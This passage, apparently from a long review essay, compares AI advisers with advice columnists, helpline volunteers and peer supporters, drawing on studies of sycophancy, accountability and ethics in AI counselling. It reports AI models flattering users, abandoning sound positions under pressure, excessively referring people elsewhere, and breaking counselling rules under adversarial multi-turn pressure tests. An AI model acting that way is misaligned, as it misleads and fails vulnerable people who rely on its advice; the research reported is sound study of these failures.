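Readers' approval discourages flattery, but it doesn't necessarily lead to advice that would help. It also doesn't make columnists impartial, as Ann Landers's caution with unhappy Catholic wives showed.

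An AI adviser in a private conversation has no such audience, and only the person the reply is about can rate it. Developers use ratings of this kind in training, so if people rate endorsement highly, the next model will probably offer more of it. In a letter also called *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng describes sycophancy as "a predictable by-product" of training on what users prefer. Cheng and colleagues add that companies have little reason to correct it while it keeps people coming back. Helpline volunteers have nothing to sell, but they also hear only from the caller, and a grateful caller is more pleasant to talk to than an offended one.

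### Three weeks of agreement

The benefits of good advice might not show in a single conversation, so Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had twelve conversations each with an AI adviser that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and another group had no AI. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

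People with the agreeing AI felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than the other groups. They felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice, which was more self-centred than what the other groups got. But after three weeks they felt no better understood by the people around them than the neutral group did, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70). They spent just as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that talking to an AI that understood them so easily made friends and relatives seem like hard work.

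The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned to treat that measure as exploratory. The three kinds of AI also did not differ in their effect on people's general mood. So the researchers detected no lasting benefit for the people who liked their adviser most, or for those the AI challenged. In a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), as described in *Tailored to you* (2026), participants talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Following advice is a better sign that it helped than liking it, but people can follow advice without benefiting, and these participants were quick to act on the AI's personal advice but were no happier for it.

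### Do people leave when a helper disagrees?

Listeners can reasonably reply that someone who feels judged will hang up, close the chat or find a more agreeable adviser, and so won't hear the advice. On this view, satisfaction may not prove that the help was good, but people need some of it to stay long enough to be helped. Meng makes a similar argument about AI, warning that a less sycophantic system might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

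People do give lower ratings to advisers who disagree with them. Naveed and Fain had 200 people talk to one of four versions of the same AI about contested questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. They instructed one version to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful. People rated that version 3.66 for respect on a five-point scale, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and were less satisfied with it than with any other. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people talk briefly to an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeing one. They chose it mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

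But people who dislike disagreement don't necessarily stop talking to an AI that disagrees with them. In Naveed and Fain's study, participants exchanged about as many messages with the accurate version as with the flattering ones. In the three-week study, people whom the AI challenged were not significantly more likely to drop out. Advice that people dislike can still influence them. For a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff asked people to make a moral decision, gave them advice from an AI or a human, and let them decide again. They were much less likely to stick to their first choice when the advice opposed it, whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

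However, Naveed and Fain paid their participants, as did Ibrahim and colleagues, who also gave a bonus for finishing. Ruth wasn't being paid to stay, and could close the chat and try another one. The disagreements in these studies were also fairly mild. A caller in despair has more to lose by hanging up than a participant who has just heard a good argument against the four-day week, so a helpline is right to be more careful with her.

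Advisers may face a less stark choice between pleasing people and being honest with them than these studies suggest. Naveed and Fain's most sycophantic version earned no better ratings than the ordinary one, so past some point extra flattery doesn't raise ratings. They also point out that they didn't separate disagreement from tone. Cheng and colleagues did, and in their vignettes the endorsing adviser's advantage in moral trust was smaller when the replies were warm. Ibrahim and colleagues used a second AI pass to remove validating language from the neutral AI's replies. Some of the people who preferred the agreeing AI may therefore have wanted sympathy more than endorsement, and a helper can sympathise with Ruth about three weeks of silence while still telling her to apologise first. To find out whether she would stay to hear that advice, researchers would have to give some people sympathy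 with unwelcome advice and others plain endorsement, and let all of them leave when they wanted.

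## How AI advisers compare with human helpers, and which methods they can adopt

An AI adviser could, in principle, combine the strengths of several kinds of human helper. It can ask Ruth whether she warned Nina and get an answer within seconds, which a columnist can't do. Unlike a helpline volunteer, it also doesn't have to end the conversation because other callers are waiting, so it has time to listen first and still tell her later that she should apologise. In tests, though, AI advisers have tended to go along with the user and to offer solutions before finding out much about the problem.

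### Protecting the user's self-image

Several recent studies borrow their method from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the team that ran the *Science* experiments on taking sides. The tests start from the idea of "face", described by the sociologist Erving Goffman in 1955, which here means the self-image a person wants to keep in front of others. An adviser can protect Ruth's face by telling her that she meant well, or by avoiding anything that would correct or direct her. The researchers call it social sycophancy when an AI system does this to excess.

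They compared replies from 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with human answers to the 3,027 general requests for advice that the Science paper also used.

| What the reply did | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Gave no clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Left the user's framing unchallenged | 88% | 60% |

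A reply counted in these figures isn't necessarily a mistake. The columnist's reply telling Ruth that being called a snake must have been horrible would probably count in the first row, and the reply from the Samaritans volunteer who declined to tell her what to do would count in the second. Cheng and colleagues accept that whether such replies are appropriate depends on the situation. The third row is more worrying, because an answer that accepts someone's wrong framing can't help them much. But people also left the framing unchallenged more often than not, so this is partly a human habit.

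Another of their tests gives clearer evidence of sycophancy. The researchers took 1,591 quarrels from r/AmITheAsshole in which voters had decided the writer was not in the wrong, and had GPT-4o rewrite each post from the other person's point of view. A consistent adviser should clear one of the two. In 48% of the quarrels, the models cleared both. In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who has called her young and stupid, and GPT-4o told each of them that she was not in the wrong. An adviser like this would tell Ruth that her parents had a right to know and, if Nina also wrote to it, tell Nina that her sister had betrayed her.

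But the rewritten posts aren't perfectly neutral. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reproduces one in which a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the mother's version, the outing was a "much-needed night" with her coworkers. A fair-minded adviser might go easier on her after reading that, so some of the 48% may be reasonable.

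### Seeing harm without saying "leave"

Protecting face can also make an adviser too timid with someone who has done nothing wrong. A woman wrote to another Reddit forum, r/relationship_advice, about a partner who monitored her location and restricted her friendships. The most popular reply began, "This is textbook abuse. Leave." An AI model asked if she had tried talking openly with him about how his behaviour made her feel.

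*Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared the top-voted replies to 11,565 posts from this forum with advice from four inexpensive models: DeepSeek V3.2, Ministral 8B, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The comparison used counts of words and phrases, including a measure that rises towards 1 as replies mention leaving more and staying less. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments leaned towards leaving, the top replies scored 0.87 and the models between 0.34 and 0.57.

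When the researcher asked the four models to classify the problem in each post, all four chose a harmful category for 891 posts. Their advice on those posts still scored only 0.39 for leaving, compared with 0.64 for the top replies, so failure to identify the harm does not fully explain the gap.

The models also didn't leave the decision to the woman, as a Samaritans volunteer would. A volunteer wouldn't tell her to leave, but wouldn't tell her to talk to her partner either. Suggesting a talk assumes the relationship will continue and makes her responsible for improving it.

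The Reddit replies are a baseline for comparison, not a standard of good advice. Voters on the forum favour confident replies and advice to leave, and the commenters have heard only one side. They also tend to assume the poster has money and somewhere to go. Even strong agreement among them may not mean a case is clear. Controlling behaviour accounted for 28% of the posts on which they agreed but only 8% of all posts, while family conflicts and cultural differences rarely produced agreement. Van Nuenen concludes that commenters are most certain when a post fits a story they already know, which isn't necessarily when the situation is most serious. A model that advised leaving as often as the commenters do would no doubt give that advice to some people who shouldn't leave.

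### Do newer models still give way?

Most of the models in these two studies are now out of date. In September 2026, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, in *FIGS*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Each talked to a simulated user who sent five messages and kept pressing for a particular answer. In one conversation, the user was anxious about a performance review and wanted help to justify manipulating test data. Another AI model then judged whether the adviser had given way, flattered the user or weighed the evidence unfairly.

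Grok 4.6 failed in 26% of conversations, GPT-6-Astra in 27% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64%, with the other advisers in between. The most common failure, in a third of conversations on average, was to abandon a sound position because the user insisted or was upset, although the user had given no new facts. About 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of them. Problems with family and friends produced the most failures.

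These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to put models under pressure. They also made two versions of each scenario and tested both on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models. If it failed only one version, they kept that one. Otherwise, they picked one at random.

Other studies may understate the problem because researchers usually test models through an API, a connection meant for software developers, while the public uses an app or website. Klem and Peters used both routes to repeat the *ELEPHANT* tests on Reddit quarrels with four fairly recent models. Three were more sycophantic on their consumer sites. With the different kinds of social sycophancy combined, the rate was 82% on the site and 64% through the API for ChatGPT-5.3, 64% and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 57% and 47% for Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek V4 Flash was less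 sycophantic on its site, at 61% compared with 68%.

The companies may instruct their consumer products to be warmer, but the study couldn't show what caused the difference. It does show that someone who types a letter like Ruth's into a chatbot may get a more flattering answer than published tests suggest.

### What developers have tried

OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 after public complaints that it was sycophantic. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *ELEPHANT*, cites this as an example of a fault that can go unnoticed until a model is in use. The rollback dealt with one model, and sycophancy evidently persisted in later ones, since ChatGPT-5.3 had the highest rate on the consumer sites that Klem and Peters tested in 2026.

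Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sets out what the company wants from its model, Claude. Claude should talk like "a brilliant friend" who speaks frankly, admits the limits of their knowledge and doesn't encourage people to keep chatting for the sake of it. It should leave people to make their own decisions. It shouldn't tell someone that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" them when it has heard only one side, or that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan sounds right.

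These instructions borrow from both columnists and listeners. A frank friend would tell Ruth what he thought of her broken promise, while someone who heeded the warning about one-sided accounts would first want to know what she had left out. Anthropic's examples are about blaming the absent person or cheering on a rash plan. The same caution should apply to blaming the user, because an adviser who has only Ruth's letter could be as wrong about her as about Nina.

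To see how far Claude lived up to this, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, of which about 38,000 were requests for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. People argued with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where people argued and 9% of the rest. Anthropic was evaluating its own model, using another Claude model as the classifier, but Pulipaka and colleagues also found that AI advisers are more likely to flatter people who push back.

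Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship problems based on the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. During training, Claude produced two answers to each problem, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions, and improved on other subjects too. But Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this came from the new training, because many other things changed between the two models.

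### Exploring before advising

Human counsellors in crisis chats usually begin by listening. AI advisers can do the same but often don't. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek V3.2 each advise seven simulated caregivers who had just learned that a relative had dementia. The advisers wrote 1.8 to 3.3 words for every word a caregiver wrote. Their replies averaged roughly 280 to 590 words, which is a lot to take in for someone who has just had terrible news.

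All four also offered solutions before they had explored the caregiver's situation. Mistral Medium did this more than four times per conversation, and the others about once or slightly less. But none rushed past a caregiver's feelings, and they rarely strayed beyond what an adviser should take on. The study was small, with only 28 conversations. GPT-4.1 played every caregiver, and GPT-5.4 did the scoring. A real caregiver might have welcomed some early information, as some of the Australian helpline callers would have.

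Exploring a problem is harder with someone who doesn't want to talk about it. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced counsellors played difficult clients in conversations with eight Chinese-language systems. The counsellors complained that many systems offered a little sympathy and went straight to advice. Some systems took the client's side so strongly that they could have reinforced a one-sided story.

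The researchers then built a simulated help-seeker that gives short answers, holds back personal details and rejects suggestions, and tried it on 17 systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.4 did best overall but scored only 2.04 out of 5 for helping the person explore the problem before suggesting anything. Its score for keeping the person engaged was 63% lower than with a cooperative help-seeker. Even an excellent counsellor would have seen some drop, because the researchers had told the simulator to be uncooperative and gave its mood a 30% chance of getting worse at every turn. The low score for exploring is harder to excuse, since it rates what the adviser did and not how the person responded.

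GPT-5.4 did handle one of these conversations well. When the help-seeker brushed aside its opening question and asked for concrete help, it acknowledged the mismatch and gave some. The help-seeker then objected that the suggested wording would never persuade their mother. GPT-5.4 stopped offering wording and discussed what limits the help-seeker could set if she wasn't persuaded. A strict listener would also have dropped an idea the person had rejected, but wouldn't have suggested another.

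Training can improve exploration, at least in small models. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on support conversations that GPT-5.4 had written. Its exploration score rose from 1.36 to 1.78 after examples with cooperative help-seekers, to 1.86 after examples with resistant ones, and to 1.94 after a mixture. Most of the gain seems to have come from training on good examples, whichever kind of help-seeker they featured. The trained model scored nearly as high as GPT-5.4 on this measure, but GPT-5.4's own score was low.

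Some tests penalise exploring. An adviser who answered Ruth with two open questions would have given no clear guidance, and *ELEPHANT* would count that as a form of sycophancy. A model trained to do well on that measure alone might tell everybody what to do after a single message.

### Validating feelings without endorsing conduct

*FIGS* scores sympathy separately from giving way, because an adviser can get one right and the other wrong. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of someone who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A good adviser would say clearly that the earth is round and be kind about the humiliation.

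Without special instructions, seven of the eight models rarely ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings or overrode the user's choices, doing so in no more than 5.5% of the conversations designed to test this. Grok 4.6, which had also given way least often, did so in 26%. The researchers then tried two sets of written instructions. One told the models to put accuracy first. The other, which they tried on four models, kept the rules about holding a position but also asked the models to show proportionate warmth and attend to what the user had shared.

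| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: poor validation | GPT-6-Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6-Astra: poor validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Telling a model to be accurate therefore made it less sycophantic but also colder. This coldness may partly explain why people in Naveed and Fain's study felt less respected by the AI that put accuracy above agreement. Asking for warmth as well made the improvement in honesty smaller, but still cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models, without making them colder than at the start.

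This is the best evidence so far that an AI adviser can tell Ruth she is wrong and still be kind. But Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the third set of instructions to fit the rules they used for scoring, so it may work less well when other researchers test it on different problems. Asking only for warmth would be a mistake, since training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic in research that Klem and Peters cite.

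### The absent person's view and the user's framing

In the Science experiments, replies that endorsed the user were less likely to mention the other person. But it is easy to get a model to mention them. In van Nuenen's comparison, commenters on r/relationship_advice almost never suggested seeing things from the partner's side, while GPT-4.1-nano suggested it 10 times as often and Ministral 8B 32 times as often.

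But raising the absent person's view helps some people and harms others. One man had saved for eight years while living with his parents, and resented that the cost of buying a house would fall on him because his girlfriend earned less. It would have helped to ask him how this looked to her, but a model thanked him for sharing his feelings and suggested that he reflect on his priorities. A woman whose husband checks her phone and times her trips to the grocery store has probably already thought a great deal about his point of view. An adviser that asks her to understand him better repeats what people in her position often hear, that he means well. The adviser should find out whether the user is afraid of the other person before asking the user to sympathize with them. Nothing in Ruth's letter suggests that she is afraid of Nina.

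Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting users' questions in the third person before the model answered them. For example, a question about "I" and "my younger sister" became one about a woman who had told her parents her sister's secret. They also tried training the model further on pairs of better and worse replies. Both methods had mixed results.

Questioning the framing seems to be harder for models. When Cheng and colleagues gave them 3,777 statements that took something for granted, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", the models did not challenge the assumption 86% of the time. GPT-5 did better when someone wrote that he felt he had a "psycho girlfriend". It said that it helps to look at specific behaviour instead of labels, and asked what had been happening. Another model sympathised with him about her "concerning behaviors", although it had no information about what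 she had done.

How people use a model also affects how often it accepts their framing. ChatGPT-5.3 did so about 30 percentage points more often on its consumer site than through the API. Follow-up questions may also make a model more likely to accept the user's framing. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash for advice about romantic problems and then asked, "Are you sure?" The second replies accepted the user's framing more often. This is weak evidence, because the researchers limited replies to about a paragraph and their automatic scoring of framing often disagreed with their own judgement.

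Anthropic gives a more encouraging example. A user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Claude Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but then raised a better question by pointing out that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This challenge is easier to accept because it draws only on what the user had said, much as the staged helper drew on Ruth's own wish to be the person Nina rings first.

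### Being direct about danger and referring people on

Instructions can make a model sound more decisive about danger without making it much more useful. Van Nuenen told the same four models to reply as a commenter on r/relationship_advice would. Across 500 posts, this instruction closed 38% of the gap between models and commenters in recommending that people leave, and 48% of the gap in hedging. But commenters also tell people that they are allowed to act, and the gap on that measure grew by 77%, because the models became even more inclined to validate feelings.

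The models also differed widely. One woman's boyfriend expected her to cook, clean and travel 70 miles to his flat, and told her he could just hire a chef. DeepSeek's reply ended by telling her to run, while GPT-4.1-nano thanked her for her honesty and offered seven numbered subsections of analysis. DeepSeek's answer is closer to Reddit's, but it also relies on her account alone. Newer models may do better than either.

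An adviser can be direct about danger without deciding for the person. The top reply to the woman whose husband timed her shopping called his behaviour controlling and told her, "You are allowed to have friends." Those statements name what is happening and contradict what he has been telling her, but they leave her free to decide what to do. Samaritans would probably not object to them. The reply also told her to start making an exit plan, which is a bigger step for a stranger to urge.

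Models are less reliable when the user only hints at danger. Yang and colleagues' counsellors said that systems often missed indirect signs of serious risk, treating them as ordinary distress or a casual goodbye. The simulations left out such cases because the safety controls on AI models made them hard to generate, so GPT-5.4's lead over the other systems doesn't show how it would handle a suicidal user. An AI adviser could copy 988 counsellors and ask about suicide directly when it isn't sure. It would then at least depend less on interpreting hints, though these studies didn't test this approach.

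An AI adviser can easily refer someone elsewhere, perhaps too easily. Anthropic says that Claude acknowledges its limits and recommends human help with serious legal, medical and financial questions. But some users told Claude that they had come to it because they couldn't find or afford a professional. If Claude only tells them to see one, they are no closer to getting help. It would do better to look for a free service and help them work out what to ask.

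The referral also has to suit the problem. GPT-4.1-nano suggested couples counselling to the woman whose husband timed her shopping, but she would then have had to discuss his behaviour in front of him. An adviser should say why it is recommending a service, as Philippa Perry does in her column. Having to give a reason might also have shown that couples counselling was a bad recommendation here.

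### A reply to Ruth from an AI adviser

Here is how an AI adviser that used these methods might answer Ruth's letter.

> Three weeks without a word from your sister after a scene in front of the whole family sounds miserable. I've only heard your side, but I think the promise you made to Nina has to be addressed before her apology. Your parents may well have had a right to know about the course, but Nina trusted you not to be the one who told them, and she may not want to talk about what she called you until you've said something about that. Did you warn her before you told them? If you didn't, I'd apologise for that and not ask for anything in return. If you did, there's less to apologise for, and I can help you find the words. Has anyone in the family heard from her since? She had left her course and then fell out with you all, so if nobody has, I'd find out whether she's all right before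 worrying about who apologises.

The AI adviser's reply is about 150 words, far shorter than the average in Fonseca and colleagues' study. The adviser explores less than a volunteer would before giving an opinion, but it asks for the most important fact and explains how the answer would change its advice. It also asks about Nina's safety, which the columnist and the volunteer both overlooked because they were answering a letter about an apology. It doesn't refer Ruth to anyone because she hasn't yet said anything that calls for a referral.

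The adviser would face a harder test if Ruth replied that she felt attacked and had hoped for some support. That would be a reason to be gentler, but not to change its mind. It could say that it is sorry to have made a bad week worse, and that it still thinks she should write first. The models in *FIGS* most often gave in at this point.

Suppose instead she writes what she told the staged helper, that she had twice asked Nina to tell their parents. Now the adviser should change its advice, and say so, because Ruth has less to apologise for. The recent models should manage this more easily, since all eight changed their positions in *FIGS* when the user produced good evidence. If an adviser changed its mind in both cases, it would seem equally understanding to Ruth each time, and she couldn't tell which answer to rely on.

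## What depends on a person who answers for the advice

Suppose Ruth takes the AI adviser's advice and writes to Nina first. Nina reads the message aloud to their parents as proof that Ruth was in the wrong, and the quarrel gets worse. If a columnist had given the same advice, Ruth could write to the newspaper, and he might have to defend himself in print. She can complain to the AI adviser too, and it will probably apologise at once, but it loses nothing by apologising, and nobody has to explain the advice.

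Some critics conclude that only an accountable helper should say certain things to a stranger. Such a helper is identifiable, has to give reasons to others, and bears some of the consequences of bad advice. Many human helpers are not very accountable by that standard either.

### The parts of accountability

| | Columnist | Helpline volunteer | Peer supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name and reputation | Yes | Callers seldom know her name | Yes |
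| A supervisor and debriefing | An editor | Usually | Usually, if a service employs them |
| Someone who checks the actual words | Editors and readers | Only if the line monitors calls | Rarely |
| Public objection | Yes | No | Only from other members of a group |
| Dismissal or liability | Can lose the column | Can lose an unpaid role | Can lose a job |
| Shared experience | By chance | By chance | Yes |
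| Living with the result | Seldom learns it | Seldom learns it | Often sees the person again |

The volunteer on an anonymous line faces the fewest checks on her advice. A caller can't name her, no reader will object to what she said, and she rarely finds out what happened next. She answers to her service, which trains her and can stop her taking calls. But a supervisor who hears only the volunteer's account may not realise that a call went as badly as the worst that Mishara's team overheard.

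A columnist works in public but risks little beyond embarrassment. A court is very unlikely to hold her liable for advising someone to leave a marriage. Since a team of editors took over Dear Abby in 2026, its readers have had only a company's name to rely on, much as ChatGPT's users do.

The table includes shared experience, which isn't strictly a form of accountability, because it gives a peer supporter a good answer when someone asks, "Who are you to tell me that?"

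Volunteers who never learn what became of a caller can still worry about her. Knowing they may worry gives them a reason to be careful during the call, even if no supervisor ever hears about it. Nobody has shown that an AI adviser has anything comparable to this conscience. A company could supply most of the other parts of accountability, so a general complaint that AI advisers aren't accountable is not enough to make the case against them.

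### Standing to criticise

Philosophers say a critic lacks standing when they have no right to criticise someone or demand an explanation, even if the criticism is true. G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) describes two ways to silence a critic without denying the charge. The person criticised can reply that the critic has done the same thing, or that the critic helped to bring it about. Ruth could use the second reply against her mother if her mother had spent the spring pressing her for news of Nina. People also tell critics to mind their own business, but Ruth can hardly say that to a columnist she wrote to.

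Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) explains why the standing to make a demand might depend on being answerable oneself. Suppose a man has his foot on yours. You can tell him that it hurts and hope he cares about pain, but anyone else could give him the same reason. Or you can demand that he move his foot, which asserts a right against him. Darwall thinks such demands make sense only between people who are accountable to each other, so the man must be able to demand the same of you.

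Most of what a helper tells Ruth is of the first kind. "Nina had no warning before your parents knew" gives Ruth a reason to think again, and she can check it herself, whether she hears it from a friend, a newspaper or a machine. "Nina could fairly expect an apology" describes a demand that Nina is entitled to make. If the helper adds "You should be ashamed of yourself", he makes a demand of his own. On Darwall's account he can do this because he lives under the same rules, and Ruth could say it to him if he broke a promise. A chatbot probably could not make the same demand, because Ruth cannot hold it to those rules in return.

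Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier says, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits, not his goodwill. Nina trusted Ruth, which is why she called Ruth a snake and not just unreliable. If Ruth relies on a chatbot and it is wrong, she is in much the same position as Kant's neighbours, unless she has come to believe that it cares about her.

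Macalester Bell argued in *The Standing to Blame* (2013) that critics don't need standing, since even a hypocrite's criticism can be correct and do some good. Standing also doesn't seem necessary for changing someone's mind, judging by the letters that got heavy drinkers to cut down and the disapproving AI replies in the *Science* experiments.

Standing matters more when the criticism is unfair, as it could be in the clinics that borrowed Synanon's methods, where patients couldn't answer back. Ruth can argue with an AI adviser as often as she likes, but she learns little when it backs down, because many models back down when anyone insists. A columnist who withdraws a criticism has to admit to his readers that he misjudged her, so he probably won't withdraw it unless she has told him something new.

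### What peer supporters said about AI

Peer supporters have no clinical licence, so they depend heavily on this kind of standing. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 16 peer specialists and 10 service users from a New Jersey organisation run by people with experience of mental illness or addiction. Participants looked at comic strips about an AI system that would recommend services and activities to use in support sessions, then discussed what might go well or badly. One peer specialist said their authority came from "shared responsibility, lived experience, mutuality" and from being there for someone as an equal.

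The peer specialists feared being blamed for the system's mistakes. One had asked an AI tool about a housing authority and received two wrong web addresses, a street address that apparently didn't exist and a dead phone number. A peer specialist who passed these on to someone looking for housing would have to face that person afterwards. Another specialist said that a ridiculous answer from the AI would "a hundred percent lessen the trust" between peer specialists and the people they serve.

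Advice can also be sound in general but useless to the person who gets it. Participants gave the examples of recommending eight hours' sleep to someone who doesn't know where they will sleep that night, and referring someone to a service in the next town when they have no bus to get there. A peer supporter who has been homeless would be less likely to make the first mistake.

Service users and peer specialists had reservations about AI but also saw uses for it. One service user who couldn't get through to the Social Security office by phone thought an AI system could explain what to do. Peer specialists liked the idea of help with notes and forms, but they wanted to check its suggestions and put them in their own words. If a suggestion turned out to be wrong, they thought the peer specialist should admit it, explain what had happened and work out a correction with the service user.

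The study is about a tool for peer specialists, not a chatbot that someone consults alone. None of the ten service users had used generative AI in peer support and half had never used it at all, so they were judging largely from comic strips. The peer specialists also had jobs to protect. Still, their point about repairing mistakes applies however good the AI is, because even an excellent adviser will sometimes be wrong.

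### An adviser with nobody behind it

If Ruth consults a chatbot alone, there isn't even a peer specialist to blame. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) calls this "advisory intimacy without a subject". The user feels that someone understands and cares about her, but no single person or organisation is that someone.

They divide the experience into four illusions. A tidy account of the quarrel makes Ruth feel that she understands it, and its even tone makes the advice sound neutral. Because the adviser is always available and never impatient, she feels it cares about her. She also believes she is only using a tool and remains in control, although the tool has influenced which options she considers. Engineers, product designers, the company, regulators and Ruth herself all carry some of the responsibility, but none of them chose the words she read, and each can blame the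 others.

Bertina and Shakeri, who work at an AI company, present much of this as a theory that still needs testing. They rely heavily on the fact that a language model by itself doesn't remember earlier conversations, so it can't learn from giving someone bad advice or keep a promise to do better. But they accept that the products built around models often have memory. A company can also retrain a model and improve its advice to everyone, whereas a volunteer who learns from a bad call improves only her own. The first three illusions aren't unique to AI either, since a good columnist can make Ruth feel understood by someone who has read only one letter.

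The illusion of control is the most relevant to accountability. According to a review that Bertina and Shakeri cite, people often give AI recommendations substantial weight but hold the AI less responsible than they would a human. If so, Ruth might follow a chatbot's advice as readily as a columnist's and then blame only herself.

Professional therapists answer to licensing boards and must follow codes of conduct. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined how well AI would follow such rules. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors wrote instructions telling models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3 to act as cognitive behavioural therapists. They tested the instructions on themselves in 110 sessions and discussed the results weekly. Three licensed psychologists then assessed 27 simulated sessions based on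 real counselling transcripts.

The researchers identified 15 kinds of ethical violation, several of which involve challenge. In one simulated session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born. The AI called this a heavy burden, and all three psychologists thought it had reinforced a belief it should have questioned. The AI also made the opposite mistake, telling a peer counsellor that their own actions were contributing to their mental health problems. When another client wrote that they felt lonely and depressed, the AI replied that it couldn't help and suggested talking to someone else. One psychologist pointed out that this client had mentioned being rejected, and that the AI had then rejected them too.

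The psychologists and peer counsellors also objected to phrases such as "I understand" because, in their view, the AI has no self that could understand. They considered any self-disclosure by a model deceptive. The AI adviser's reply to Ruth probably avoids this objection, because it said her three weeks sounded miserable without claiming to know the feeling.

The models tested are long out of date, and the study didn't assess human counsellors by the same standards, so it can't show that AI breaks the rules more often than people do. Better models won't solve the lack of a licensing board, though. In a statement quoted in IFLScience's *AI chatbots found to violate ethical standards*, Iftikhar said that boards can hold human therapists liable for malpractice, but that for AI counsellors "there are no established regulatory frameworks". Columnists and volunteers don't have a licensing board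 either, so this criticism applies most strongly to products that claim to offer therapy, such as the "Therapist" persona on the chatbot site Character.AI, which described itself as a licensed counsellor.

### Can the company answer instead?

Companies can reply that they are easier to hold responsible than an anonymous volunteer. They have a permanent address, lawyers, and the money to pay if a court finds them liable. They can keep logs, reread exactly what a model wrote, and publish reports of serious incidents. They can also check a million conversations for sycophancy, as Anthropic did, while a helpline is unlikely to know so precisely how often its volunteers take the caller's side.

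Outsiders can audit models too. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Support Crosses the Line*, worked with mental health experts to extract 106 principles from Chinese laws and professional codes. They had GPT-4.1 generate scenarios in which a user's request conflicts with one of these principles, and kept 1,058 after an automatic check and a review by two experts. Another AI played the user for up to 15 turns. Before each message, it tried out tactics, such as claiming urgency or telling the adviser that it was the only one the user could trust, and favoured those that seemed most likely to succeed.

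| Model | Broke a rule in its first reply | Broke a rule at some point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| SoulChat (built for mental health support) | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| ChatCounselor (built for mental health support) | 66.7% | 94.1% |

Few real users would apply pressure this skilfully, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use. The test also used one model both to play the user and to judge the replies. A regulator could still use a test like this to compare products, and would have found that the two specialist counsellors did worse than the general models in the table.

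An audit produces a rate, but Ruth wants to know why the adviser told her in particular to write first. She can ask the chatbot, but the reasons it gives may not be what led it to that advice. An employee could read the log, but a company with many millions of users won't assign someone to a family quarrel. Ruth may not want that anyway, since the more conversations employees read, the less private the service becomes.

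The company also decides what to measure and publish, and it earns more if people keep coming back. Outsiders can therefore use audits and logs to hold it responsible only if they can demand to see them.

### Courts and legislators in late 2026

The best-known attempt to make an AI company answer for its chatbot's advice is *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025 by the family of a teenager who died by suicide. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. They allege that OpenAI blocked users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

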